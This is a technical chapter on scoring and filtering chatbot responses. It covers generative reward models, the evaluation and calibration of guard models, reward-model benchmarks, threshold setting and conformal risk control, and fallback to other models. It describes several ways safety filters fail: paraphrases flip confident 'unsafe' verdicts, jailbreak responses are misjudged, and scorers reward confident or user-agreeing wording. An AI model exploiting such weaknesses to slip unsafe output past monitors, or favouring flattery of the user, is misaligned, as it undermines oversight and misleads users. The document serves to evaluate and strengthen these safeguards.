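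Most requests don't have a single correct answer, so a scorer also needs criteria for judging responses. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model, DeepSeek-GRM, to write its own. It reads the prompt and the candidates, writes criteria that suit them, discusses how each candidate meets them, and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. During the main stage of training on comparisons, it received a reward of 1 if it gave the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise. Developers therefore needed people's choices of the best response, but no human-written examples of good criteria. Removing the criteria lowered average accuracy across four benchmarks from 69.9% to 67.5%.

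DeepSeek-GRM can also assess the same candidates several times, often with different criteria, and add up the scores. With 32 assessments, a candidate's total can range from 32 to 320, so ties are less likely than with a single score from 1 to 10. Average accuracy rose from 67.9% with one randomly sampled assessment to 71.0% with 32. It reached 72.8% when a second reward model judged the assessments and the system counted only the better half.

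Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained a Bradley-Terry reward model from the same base model, on almost the same comparison data. The averages are close, but the two scorers are good at different things:

| Accuracy at choosing the best response | Bradley-Terry | DeepSeek-GRM, one assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Average across four benchmarks | 68.6% | 69.9% |
| Tasks with checkable answers | 66.7% | 59.8% |
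| Most helpful of several | 64.0% | 62.3% |
| Most harmless of several | 33.6% | 57.0% |
| More harmless of two | 51.0% | 76.1% |

(DeepSeek-GRM's figures here are for its most likely assessment instead of a randomly sampled one, which is why the average is 69.9% and not 67.9%.)

The Bradley-Terry model was barely better than chance at choosing the more harmless of two responses. One possible reason is that its training data mostly concerned helpfulness and correctness, whereas a model that writes criteria can draw on what it has already learned about harm. The comparison doesn't test this explanation, but it does show that a scorer can do well on average and still be useless for safety.

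DeepSeek-GRM seems to have made errors on tasks with checkable answers mainly because it lacked the correct answer. When Liu, Wang and colleagues supplied it, accuracy rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. Longer reasoning helps with such tasks, but not with all tasks. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 95.6% on the reasoning questions in a sample from one benchmark but only 73.3% on the safety questions. On the full sets, DeepSeek-GRM scored 83.8% on reasoning and 88.0% on safety. R1 had no special training as a scorer, so this doesn't show that reasoning makes safety judgements worse.

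### What written assessments cost

Suppose each assessment takes 500 tokens and covers all 16 candidates at once. Running 32 assessments then takes 16,000 tokens, while writing 16 candidates of 50 tokens each takes 800. The assessments can run in parallel, so users may not have to wait much longer, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

The same computation could pay for more candidates instead. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared these two uses, mainly on maths problems. If a system writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost, in units of one solution, is:

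C = S(1 + λV)

Writing 16 solutions and checking each one 32 times, with checks twice as long as solutions, takes as much computation as writing 1,040 solutions and choosing the most common final answer. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, checking needed 8 times as much computation to match this majority vote, and 128 times as much to improve on its best result by 3.8%. The test used 128 problems, so that improvement is only a few more correct answers. Checking was more useful on the hardest problems, where the relative improvement was up to 30%.

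Open conversation has no equivalent of this majority vote, because 16 good replies may all be different. A chatbot's developers would have to compare written assessments with a conventional scorer instead. DeepSeek-GRM's results suggest that written assessments could be worth the extra computation for judging harm, but much less so for judging helpfulness, where the Bradley-Terry model did slightly better.

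Developers could also spend the computation on a larger scorer instead of on repeated assessments. The 27-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-GRM scored 88.5% on one benchmark with 32 assessments, about the same as a 671-billion-parameter version with one. But the larger version had less training and no reinforcement learning, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of repeated assessment.

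### Self-scoring or a separate scorer

Self-scoring saves a lot of computation only if a separate scorer would have to be about as big as the generator. Singhi and colleagues estimate the computation for each token as proportional to the model's number of parameters. Suppose again that there are 16 candidates of 50 tokens each and a conversation of 1,000 tokens. LaMDA's method adds 128 tokens to give each candidate four scores. A separate scorer has to read 1,800 tokens if it processes the conversation once and reuses the results. If it has a tenth as many parameters as the generator, it uses about as much computation as the generator uses for 180 tokens.

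A greater concern is that a model may miss its own mistakes. Suppose 10% of the generator's responses contain a false claim. A scorer that misses a fifth of these would let through false claims in 2% of all responses. If the generator scores its own responses and misses four-fifths of them because it learned the same false facts, the figure would be 8%. These miss rates are invented, but DeepSeek-GRM improved when it was given correct answers, which suggests that missing knowledge can be a serious problem for a scorer.

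A separate model doesn't necessarily have different knowledge. Sparrow's scorers shared four-fifths of their layers with the generator, so they may well have had many of the same gaps. Any scorer can also learn the raters' mistakes, such as a popular false belief about health. Giving the scorer information that the generator lacked may therefore help more than making it a separate model. Sparrow's preference model had access to the search results that a reply was based on, but the generator usually did too.

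A model might also score its own writing higher than equally good writing by others. Showing this bias would take at least two models, each scoring its own responses and the other's, and human ratings of all the responses. A model has the bias if it overrates its own responses, relative to the human ratings, by more than the other model overrates them. Singhi and colleagues used the same model to solve problems and check solutions, but comparing this method with a majority vote can't isolate the bias.

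Even if the model prefers its own writing, this may not affect a ranking, because all the candidates come from the same generator. Overrating them all equally would make a filter too lenient but would not change their order. The ranking would suffer if the model gave the highest scores to the responses most typical of its own writing, because it would again be choosing partly by likelihood, which favoured Meena's dullest replies about the ocean.

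## Checking the scores before relying on them

A low training loss shows only that a scorer fits the responses it was trained on. Before using it, a team should test on new responses whether its scores match people's labels, how many misses and false alarms it makes at the intended threshold, whether its probabilities match observed frequencies, and whether it picks a good response from a full set of candidates. The team should run all four tests, in roughly that order, because a scorer can do well on one and badly on another.

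### Agreement with new labels

The team sets aside some labelled conversations before training and later compares the scorer's output with those labels. It has to set aside whole conversations, because if one reply to a message is in the training data and another is in the test data, the scorer may do well just by memorizing the message.

A safety scorer's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the replies are safe. In LaMDA's safety data, 86.5% of the replies counted as safe, so a scorer that called every reply safe would be 86.5% accurate but filter out nothing. Disagreement among raters also limits how accurate a scorer can be. Raters in the Meena experiments agreed on sensibleness only 76% of the time, so a scorer can't be expected to match individual raters 95% of the time.

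Conversations set aside at random probably resemble the training data more than future ones will, so leaving a whole topic out of training is a harder test. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a classifier trained without certain risk topics and then tested on prompts about them. Accuracy dropped notably on only one topic, copyright violations, where it was 62.2%. The classifier may have needed examples of that topic because a request for song lyrics, for instance, doesn't sound dangerous.

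### Misses and false alarms at the threshold

Accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally, so the team should also count them separately, at the threshold it plans to use. Most evidence on this comes from guard models, which are separate scorers that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve existing guards with its own, LLaDA-Guard, on six datasets held out of LLaDA-Guard's training.

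They measured ranking with AUPRC, which covers all possible thresholds and reaches 100% if every unsafe item scores above every safe one. For performance at a fixed threshold of 0.5, they used F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe items that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A seventh dataset contained only harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito", so every flag was a false alarm.

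| Guard | AUPRC | F1 at 0.5 | False alarms on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 77.3% | 35.3% | 2.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3% | 78.1% | 5.2% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 81.4% | 70.1% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 82.8% | 19.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7% | 84.8% | 23.0% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7% | 84.9% | 12.1% |

ShieldGemma's problem was mostly its threshold. On one set of responses, its scores ranked the unsafe ones well (AUPRC 90.9%), but its F1 was 26.2%. If all its flags were correct, it caught only about 15% of the unsafe responses. A different threshold would have caught many more. Granite Guardian had the opposite problem and flagged nearly three-quarters of the harmless prompts. LLaDA-Guard had the highest F1, but its lead over WildGuard was tiny and its own developers ran the comparison.

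Some scorers leave no useful threshold to choose. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard for images and text that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. The guard gave scores of almost exactly zero or one 99.8% of the time. When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of safe items, it kept about a tenth of its recall. Teams that want a scorer to write an assessment, as DeepSeek-GRM does, so that it judges harm better should check that its scores still vary enough to set a threshold.

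Measuring a low miss rate requires many unsafe examples. A filter that misses 1% of unsafe responses still has a 5% chance of catching all 300 in a test. If 13.5% of responses are unsafe, as in LaMDA's safety data, teams would have to label about 2,200 responses to find 300 unsafe ones. If only 1% are unsafe, they would have to label about 30,000, so teams usually need people to provoke unsafe responses deliberately. The resulting sample can be used to estimate the miss rate, but it is a poor guide to how often users will encounter misses.

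### Whether 0.9 means 90%

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how closely a scorer's confidence matches how often it is right. Testers sort its verdicts into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, and N is the total number of verdicts. If a scorer gives 800 verdicts at 0.95 confidence, of which 85% are right, and 200 at 0.65 confidence, of which 60% are right, its ECE is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%.

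Guard models often do worse than this. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards and found average errors between 11.4% and 28.0% when the guards judged responses. The guards tended to be overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

A low ECE doesn't make a scorer useful. A scorer that gave every reply in LaMDA's safety data a 0.865 probability of being safe would have an ECE of zero but couldn't distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones. Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a scorer gives 50 "safe" and 50 "unsafe" verdicts, all at 0.9 confidence. If it is right about all the "unsafe" verdicts and 40 of the "safe" ones, its ECE is zero because 90 of the 100 verdicts are right. But one in five of the responses that the filter passes is unsafe, twice as many as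 the score suggests. It therefore helps to count how many of the responses that score between, say, 0.85 and 0.95 are safe.

Temperature scaling is a correction for overconfidence that takes little compute. It divides the scorer's raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" by a constant, as temperature does when a generator samples tokens. With a constant of 2, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The order of the responses stays the same, so this can't repair a bad ranking. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that it cut the ECE of a guard that doesn't write out its reasoning from 4.3% to 1.5%. Liu, Huang and colleagues found it much less effective when they chose each constant on one small set of prompts and applied it to other datasets. The average error on responses fell for eight of the nine guards, but never by more than 3.3 points, and rose for MD-Judge, which had been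 the best calibrated. A team should choose the constant using responses from its own system.

Differences between preference scores can be tested, though the scores themselves are not probabilities that a response is safe or good. When the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose one response over another 73% of the time, they should choose it in about 73% of such pairs.

### From pairs to the best of eight

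Developers usually test a reward model on pairs and report how often it prefers the response that people preferred. Best-of-N uses only the top of the ranking, though, and average accuracy on pairs can hide a failure there. Here are eight candidates, from A (the best) to H (the worst), as two invented scorers rank them:

| | Ranking, highest score first |
|---|---|
| True quality | A B C D E F G H |
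| First scorer | A B D C H G F E |
| Second scorer | H A B C D E F G |

Eight candidates make 28 pairs. The first scorer misorders C and D, along with all six pairs among the bottom four. The second scorer puts the worst candidate first and ranks the rest correctly, which gets seven pairs wrong. Both scorers order 21 of the 28 pairs correctly, or 75%, but the first returns the best response and the second returns the worst.

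*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests for this. The team collected responses from 14 language models to over 3,000 real user prompts, covering 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. GPT-4 listed five features that a good answer to each prompt should have, then scored the responses on a five-point scale. The team used these scores to make more than 18,000 pairs of responses, as well as lists of one better response and at least two worse ones. A reward model passes a list only if it ranks the better response above all the others.

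Scores on the lists averaged 17.5 points lower than scores on pairs. Some drop is expected, because random scoring would also fall from 50% to 33% or less. The lists are useful mainly because models with nearly the same accuracy on pairs can score very differently on them. On harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 66.1% of pairs and a reward model called ArmoRM on 66.3%, but Gemini passed 29.9% of the lists and ArmoRM 49.7%. Safety policies, rather than poor judgement, may explain part of Gemini's low score on the lists, since Zhou and colleagues report that such policies led some general-purpose models to give neutral verdicts on harmful material.

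They also found that being good at judging helpfulness didn't make a model good at judging harmlessness. Among the top ten models, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.57. Some of this negative correlation probably comes from looking only at the top ten, because a model that is poor at one task has to be good at the other to rank that high. The weakest models on the full list were weak at both. The result is still a good reason to test a safety scorer and a quality scorer separately.

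*RMB* uses labels from GPT-4. In a sample of 200 pairs, these labels agreed with human annotators on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. When two strong reward models differ by a few points on *RMB*, the higher score may therefore reflect closer agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

### Whether benchmark scores predict good selection

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a benchmark can predict best-of-N results. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with four responses, only one of which is right, so guessing scores 25% on them. Another set of prompts has several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, a reward model should score every right answer above the wrong ones without scoring one right answer much higher than another.

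Malik and colleagues then drew 16 candidates per prompt from one generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and used each of 113 reward models to select the best one. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of the candidates it selected was 0.87. Most test tasks had checkable answers, in areas like maths, coding and factual questions, so the figure may not hold for open conversation. *RM-Bench* (2024) also links higher benchmark scores with better best-of-N results, but only for code and maths.

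Newer benchmarks cover narrower uses, and Fein, Lamparth and colleagues still used *RewardBench 2* as their general test in 2026. For counselling dialogue, *PRMB* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.633 between *RewardBench 2* rankings and best-of-N results, compared with 0.700 for its own rankings. The reported p-values are consistent with a sample of nine reward models, which is far too few to distinguish those two figures. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether a reward model can follow an individual user's preferences, reports a rank correlation with best-of-N results of only 0.26, though the figure for the two benchmarks it was compared with was 0.09. Benchmarks also predict results less reliably when developers use the reward model to train a generator instead of to choose among its responses. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.382 between accuracy on *RewardBench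 2* and results after such training.

Benchmarks can help a team shortlist scorers, but the team needs to test them on its own candidate outputs before choosing one. Public benchmarks mix responses from many models, and some of the incorrect responses in *RewardBench 2* come from models instructed to make mistakes. Sixteen responses sampled from one model may differ much less and so be harder to rank.

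To test a scorer, people rate every candidate response for a sample of prompts. The team can then compare the average rating of the scorer's choices with the averages for random choices and for the best candidates. By this measure, SPoT's ranker achieved 87% of the possible improvement over random choice. This comparison is more informative than counting how often the scorer finds the best response, since choosing a close second does little harm. New raters should score the chosen responses again, because the highest of 16 ratings is often high partly because the rater was generous.

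### Length, confidence and agreement with the user

A scorer may also reward features that have little to do with quality. Selecting among many candidates makes this worse because it favours the response with the most of that feature. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) looked for such biases in five reward models, one older and four near the top of *RewardBench 2*.

A test for length bias used correct answers to grade-school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and versions of them that a language model had padded to an average of 477. It compared each version with an incorrect answer. An unbiased scorer should rate the correct answer higher equally often in both cases. The older model favoured the padded versions, as earlier research on length would suggest, but several of the newer ones penalised them, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct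 one. Their developers had tried to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

Confidence had a larger effect. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored the same wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Best-of-N with such a scorer would tend to return the most confidently worded candidate, especially on questions the generator can't answer reliably.

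One test of agreement with the user used questions that each reward model had already answered correctly by giving the right option its highest score. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The model that led *RewardBench 2*, with a score of 84.1%, did so 31% of the time. These were factual questions with known answers, and a scorer can get a good benchmark score without being tested on false suggestions.

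Some of these biases are easier to remove than others. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal states for padded answers and for short ones, took the difference between the averages, and subtracted that component from the internal state before the model computed its score. This reduced the length bias, and a similar correction reduced the penalty for hedging. With 64 candidates per maths problem, the length correction raised average best-of-N accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method failed to correct the bias towards agreeing with the user, because it also made the models less likely to agree when the user was right.

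Teams can test for formatting bias in the same way, by adding headings and bullet points to a response without changing its words. They also need separate tests for each language they support. *RMB* uses only English prompts, and Malik and colleagues list a different benchmark, M-RewardBench, for multilingual testing.

### Rewording a response

Two responses that mean the same thing should get about the same score. *reWordBench* (2025) tests this by transforming the inputs of an existing reward-model benchmark, for example by paraphrasing them (*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, 2025, counts 28 such transformations). Reward models' accuracy fell substantially even with natural changes, and often fell below chance with more adversarial ones.

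Guard models have a similar weakness, and it is worse for responses they judge unsafe. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model paraphrase responses and then check that the meaning was unchanged. Across the six guards they tested, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict less than 1% of the time when the guard had confidently called the original safe, but between 36% and 75% of the time when it had confidently called the original unsafe. These percentages appear to come from small samples (35.71%, for instance, is 5 out of 14), so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large.

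A safety filter's errors matter more in a system that draws many candidates. If a prompt leads the generator to give the same unsafe answer 16 times in different words, and each wording has an independent 10% chance of passing the filter, at least one gets through 81% of the time. Testing the filter on one response per prompt would miss this, so the team should also test it on whole sets of candidates.

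Pinneri and Louizos reduced the problem by training guards to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. This roughly halved the average rate of reversals for Llama Guard 3 8B and improved calibration. It worked less well on unfamiliar styles such as legalese and pirate talk, where Llama Guard reversed fewer of its confident "unsafe" verdicts after training but more of its confident "safe" ones.

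A guard may also be scoring the user's prompt instead of the response. Liu, Huang and colleagues replaced responses with a single space, which can't be unsafe whatever the user asked. Llama Guard 3 still gave the blank response an average 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt and only 16% after an unsafe one. A filter with this fault could reject all 16 candidates for a sensitive question, including the refusals. The team can check for it by pairing the same harmless reply with safe and unsafe prompts and comparing the scores.

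### When the generator changes

A scorer learns from the old generator's responses, so replacing the generator can invalidate earlier tests of the scorer even if the scorer stays the same. Liu, Huang and colleagues grouped responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) by which of ten models had written them. Llama Guard 2 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on responses from Zephyr. The researchers suggest that training a guard on responses from several models helps, and guards trained this way often classified better. But the ECE of one such guard, HarmBench-Mistral, still ranged from 3.0% to 30.1%. The groups were small and contained only responses to attacks, so ordinary use would probably produce smaller differences.

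Scores can shift because of writing style. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of a particular language model's writing, compared with other models, and tested whether this predicted the response's reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. A new generator could therefore score higher or lower just because of its style, and the filter may then pass or reject far more candidates than before.

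As a quick first check that needs no labels, the team runs the old and new generators on the same prompts and compares their scores, response lengths and rejection rates. If the filter's rejection rate rises from 5% to 15%, the new generator could be less safe or the scorer could be misjudging its style, and the team can tell which only by collecting new human labels.

The team should collect these labels on fresh candidates, drawn with the temperature and number of candidates it plans to use, and count misses and false alarms at the existing threshold. It shouldn't rely on F1 to compare generators, because F1 changes with the share of responses that are unsafe. A filter that misses 10% of unsafe responses and rejects 5% of safe ones has an F1 of 92% if half the responses are unsafe, but 63% if 5% are. The team should then check calibration, test how well the scores pick the best response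 from full sets, and repeat the tests for bias. If the new generator writes longer or more confident answers than the old one, it may expose a bias toward length or confidence that the earlier candidates varied too little to reveal.

Changing the temperature or system prompt also changes the candidates, so the team should run at least the quick check. With self-scoring, as in LaMDA, the same model generates and scores the candidates, so replacing the generator also replaces the scorer. The team then has to train the new model on ratings and repeat all the tests.

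## Filtering out unsafe candidates

After testing its safety scorer, a team has to decide how high a candidate must score to pass and what the system should do when no candidate passes. Thoppilan and colleagues describe LaMDA's filter without giving its threshold or saying what happens when every candidate fails. Both choices depend on the prompts as well as the scorer. A filter that works well on ordinary questions can pass mostly unsafe responses on dangerous ones, and the later ranking may favour the unsafe responses that the filter missed.

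### Setting the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled candidates, 200 unsafe and 800 safe, and counts both errors at three thresholds on the predicted probability of being safe:

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60 (30%) | 8 (1%) |
| 0.80 | 20 (10%) | 40 (5%) |
| 0.95 | 4 (2%) | 120 (15%) |

Moving from 0.80 to 0.95 stops 16 more unsafe candidates and rejects 80 more safe ones, so the change is worthwhile if a miss is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. But that ratio depends on the sample, in which 20% of the candidates are unsafe. If only 5% were unsafe, the same change would reject about 24 safe candidates for each extra unsafe one it stopped. The team should weight its counts to match the mix of safe and unsafe candidates it expects in use.

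With a well-calibrated score, the team can work out the threshold from the costs alone. If a candidate has probability p of being safe, passing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_miss, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × C_false alarm. Passing is better when:

p > C_miss / (C_miss + C_false alarm)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.95.

Few teams could justify a number like 19, so a common alternative is to limit one type of error and minimise the other. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) did this for two filters at the AI company Anthropic, one for prompts and one for responses. They tried different pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts within three limits on false alarms. For example, the filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate on longer conversations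 from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

The safe examples used to set a false-alarm limit can determine which filter looks best. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared detectors that read a model's internal state with the model's own refusals, at equal false-alarm rates. The detectors had no general advantage when the rate was set on 536 harmless prompts of several kinds. When it was set only on harmless prompts with alarming words, detectors trained on 2,000 examples per class caught 47 to 57 percentage points more of the harmful prompts. However, they still raised false alarms on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, which the narrower sample left out.

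Different policies also call for different thresholds. The guard models in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) label text as safe, controversial or unsafe, so a developer can block controversial text (strict mode) or allow it (loose mode). On one set of prompts, the largest model's F1 was 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On another, it was 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0% over seven sets, but this uses the better mode for each set. Most products have to choose one mode before they know which prompts will arrive, and with either mode fixed, the average is about 86%, roughly the same as the older WildGuard's 85.8%.

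### Bounding the error rate

A threshold that looks good on a labelled sample will usually do a little worse on new prompts, because the team chose it for its results on that sample. Conformal risk control is a way of choosing a threshold that allows for this. The team takes n labelled prompts, each with its full set of candidates, and counts a failure whenever at least one unsafe candidate passes. If k(t) is the number of failures at threshold t, the team chooses the loosest threshold for which:

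(k(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The chance of a failure on the next prompt is then at most α, averaged over the samples and prompts that the team might have drawn. The "+ 1" counts the next prompt as a failure. With a limit of 1%, the team can allow up to nine failures in 999 prompts and none in 99. With 50 prompts, no threshold qualifies, so the team must reject everything to stay within the limit.

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) extends this approach to language model responses, where the failure could be a false claim or toxic content. Its method requires that the system be allowed to give no response, which counts as no failure, and that a stricter filter never increase the loss.

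The second condition rules out counting failures by checking whether the response the user receives is unsafe, because a stricter filter can make that response unsafe. Suppose two candidates pass at a safety threshold of 0.90. One is safe, has a safety score of 0.92 and ranks first for quality, so the system returns it. The other is unsafe but has a safety score of 0.96. At a threshold of 0.95, only the unsafe candidate passes, so the system returns that one instead. Counting every unsafe candidate that passes avoids this problem, and the resulting limit holds however the candidates are ranked afterwards.

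The limit applies to the failure rate averaged over all prompts. If 5% of prompts were sensitive, a filter could fail on 18% of those and 0.1% of the rest and still average just under 1%. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of these methods that an exact guarantee for every type of prompt is generally impossible with a finite sample. A team can partly address this by setting a separate limit for each topic, but each topic then needs its own labelled prompts.

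The calculation also assumes that future prompts and candidates resemble the labelled ones, which may stop being true when the generator changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies thresholds that developers keep after updating a model. It classes a filter as failing closed if the update at least doubles its false alarms, and as failing open if the update at least halves them. Fewer false alarms can mean that all the scores have shifted towards "safe", including those of unsafe text.

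The method seems to work when its assumptions hold. *IntroConformal* (2026) tested it on models that answer questions about images, with a guaranteed error level of 17%. Measured error stayed below that level for every model and task, but stricter limits made the system withhold more answers. Some related methods delete doubtful claims instead of withholding the whole response. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that these deletions often leave the text incomplete or unhelpful, and that using a language model to repair it can introduce new false claims. Filtering whole candidates avoids these gaps, as long as at least one good candidate passes.

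### One filter, three kinds of prompt

Take the filter with the threshold of 0.80, which misses 10% of unsafe candidates and rejects 5% of safe ones. Assume that these rates are the same for every kind of prompt and that the system draws 16 candidates:

| Unsafe candidates before filtering | Unsafe share of survivors | Average number of survivors | Chance that all 16 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.55% | 14.5 | practically zero |
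| 50% | 9.5% | 8.4 | about 1 in 150,000 |
| 95% | 67% | 2.3 | 8.5% |

In the last row, 9.5% of all candidates are unsafe and pass, while 4.75% are safe and pass, so two thirds of the candidates that pass are unsafe. The filter detects unsafe text no worse than in the first row, but it receives many more unsafe candidates and very few safe ones.

The calculation is simpler in odds. Whatever the prompt, the filter multiplies the odds that a candidate is unsafe by the same number:

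odds after = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

The filter passes 10% of unsafe candidates and 95% of safe ones, so it multiplies the odds that a candidate is unsafe by 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. Odds of 19 to 1 fall to 2 to 1. To bring the unsafe share of survivors down to 1% on such prompts, the filter would have to miss only about 0.05% of unsafe candidates instead of 10%.

The 8.5% in the table assumes that the 16 rejections are independent. The candidates are drawn separately, but they all answer the same prompt, and some prompts are harder than others. If the generator has learned a false claim about a drug, most of its answers about that drug may repeat it, and a scorer that rejects one will probably reject the rest. Suppose each candidate has a 99% chance of rejection for half of the prompts and a 72.5% chance for the other half. The average is still 85.75%, as in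 the table, but all 16 candidates now fail 43% of the time. Any variation between prompts raises this figure, so a team that calculates it from the average rejection rate alone will underestimate how often the system has nothing to return.

### How ranking can undo the filter

The ranking step chooses one survivor, and its choice may be far from random. Suppose half the candidates are unsafe and eight pass the filter. If the quality score is indifferent to safety, the system returns an unsafe response 9.5% of the time, the same as the unsafe share of the survivors. If the quality score always prefers an unsafe survivor, one is enough, and the chance of having at least one among eight is:

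1 − (1 − 0.095)⁸ ≈ 55%

Even if the ranking is only three times as likely to select any given unsafe candidate as any given safe one among those that pass the filter, the system returns an unsafe response about a fifth of the time.

A quality score could easily favor an unsafe candidate over a safe one. In LaMDA, for example, a polite refusal that would suit many other requests should get a low specificity score, while a detailed answer to a request for dangerous instructions may be specific and interesting. Even a reward model trained on general preferences can score harmful and harmless responses with almost no preference between them, as Liu, Wang and colleagues found with the Bradley-Terry model they tested.

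A stricter filter helps most when the ranking favors unsafe candidates. The 0.95 threshold misses 2% of unsafe candidates and rejects 15% of safe ones, and 2.3% of the candidates that pass are unsafe. A ranking that always prefers unsafe candidates then returns one 15% of the time instead of 55%. The user loses little, because about seven of the 16 candidates still pass. A system that draws many candidates can therefore tolerate more false alarms than a system that draws only one.

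These figures again assume independent errors. If the filter catches every unsafe candidate on nine prompts in ten and misses every one on the tenth, its average miss rate is still 10%, but the worst ranking returns an unsafe response on only about 10% of prompts. On those prompts, the filter gives no protection, however many candidates the system draws. A team can check whether misses cluster by labelling all the candidates for a few hundred prompts. It should also label the responses that the ranking chooses, because the filter's error rates don't measure whether the ranking favours unsafe candidates that the filter missed.

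### When no candidate passes

When the filter rejects every candidate, the simplest response is to draw another batch. This works if the first batch was unlucky, but a complete rejection is also evidence that the prompt is hard. In the example with rejection rates of 99% and 72.5%, over 99% of complete rejections come from the harder half of the prompts, so the filter also rejects all of a second batch of 16 about 85% of the time.

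Drawing candidates until one passes the filter may be worse than returning no response. When 95% of the candidates for a prompt are unsafe, two-thirds of those that pass are also unsafe, so the system will usually return an unsafe response, however many candidates it draws. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) describes a more careful method that calibrates the stopping rule on labelled examples, but its guarantee can't make a generator produce good answers that are beyond its ability. Designers should at least limit the number of draws.

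The number of candidates that survive the filter is useful evidence even when it isn't zero. Suppose the system treats fewer than four survivors out of 16 as a failure. If rejections are independent, this rule would stop about 82% of the prompts for which 95% of candidates are unsafe, but only 0.6% of those for which half are. Clustered errors would make this difference smaller, so the team would have to choose the cut-off from its own data.

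Once the system stops drawing candidates, it can return a fixed reply. People can check the wording beforehand, and the reply should bypass the filter, since some guards give even a blank response a low score after an unsafe prompt. A fixed reply takes almost no compute, but a single one won't suit every user. Someone who mentions self-harm needs a different reply from someone who asks how to make a weapon. The generator could write a refusal instead, which would fit the conversation better, but the filter would have to check it like any other response.

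Another option is to pass the prompt to a different model. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), most interfaces send blocked cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and in the card's tests, blocked biology requests went to Claude Opus 5. These models can do less harm with a dangerous request but can still answer a harmless one. Users see a notice that the model has changed, and according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the less capable model stays selected until the user switches back.

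A fallback like this makes false alarms less harmful, which justifies a stricter filter. In the earlier formula, a miss was 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold was 0.95. If giving the user a somewhat weaker answer does only a quarter as much harm as giving no answer, a miss becomes 76 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold rises to about 0.987.

When Anthropic ran its automated behaviour tests on the whole system, falling back to the replacement model made several scores slightly worse, because that model behaved less well than Fable 5.1. Anthropic argues that this matters less because the replacement is also less able to help someone planning harm. This argument applies more to misuse than to ordinary errors, which a less capable model may make more often.

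### Checking responses as they are written

LaMDA's filter checked finished candidates. Many chatbots now show text as the model writes it, which is hard to combine with ranking because the system can't pick the best candidate until all of them are finished. The filters described here that were deployed in 2025 and 2026 check a single response, so a rejection leads directly to a refusal or a fallback.

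The delay depends on how often the system waits for the filter. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for three arrangements. N is the number of tokens in the response, v the writing speed in tokens per second, M the number of chunks (roughly sentences) and D the time for one check:

- Check the whole response at the end: N/v + D
- Pause after each chunk to check it: N/v + M × D
- Check each chunk while the model writes the next: N/v + (M − 1) × max(0, D − N/(Mv)) + D

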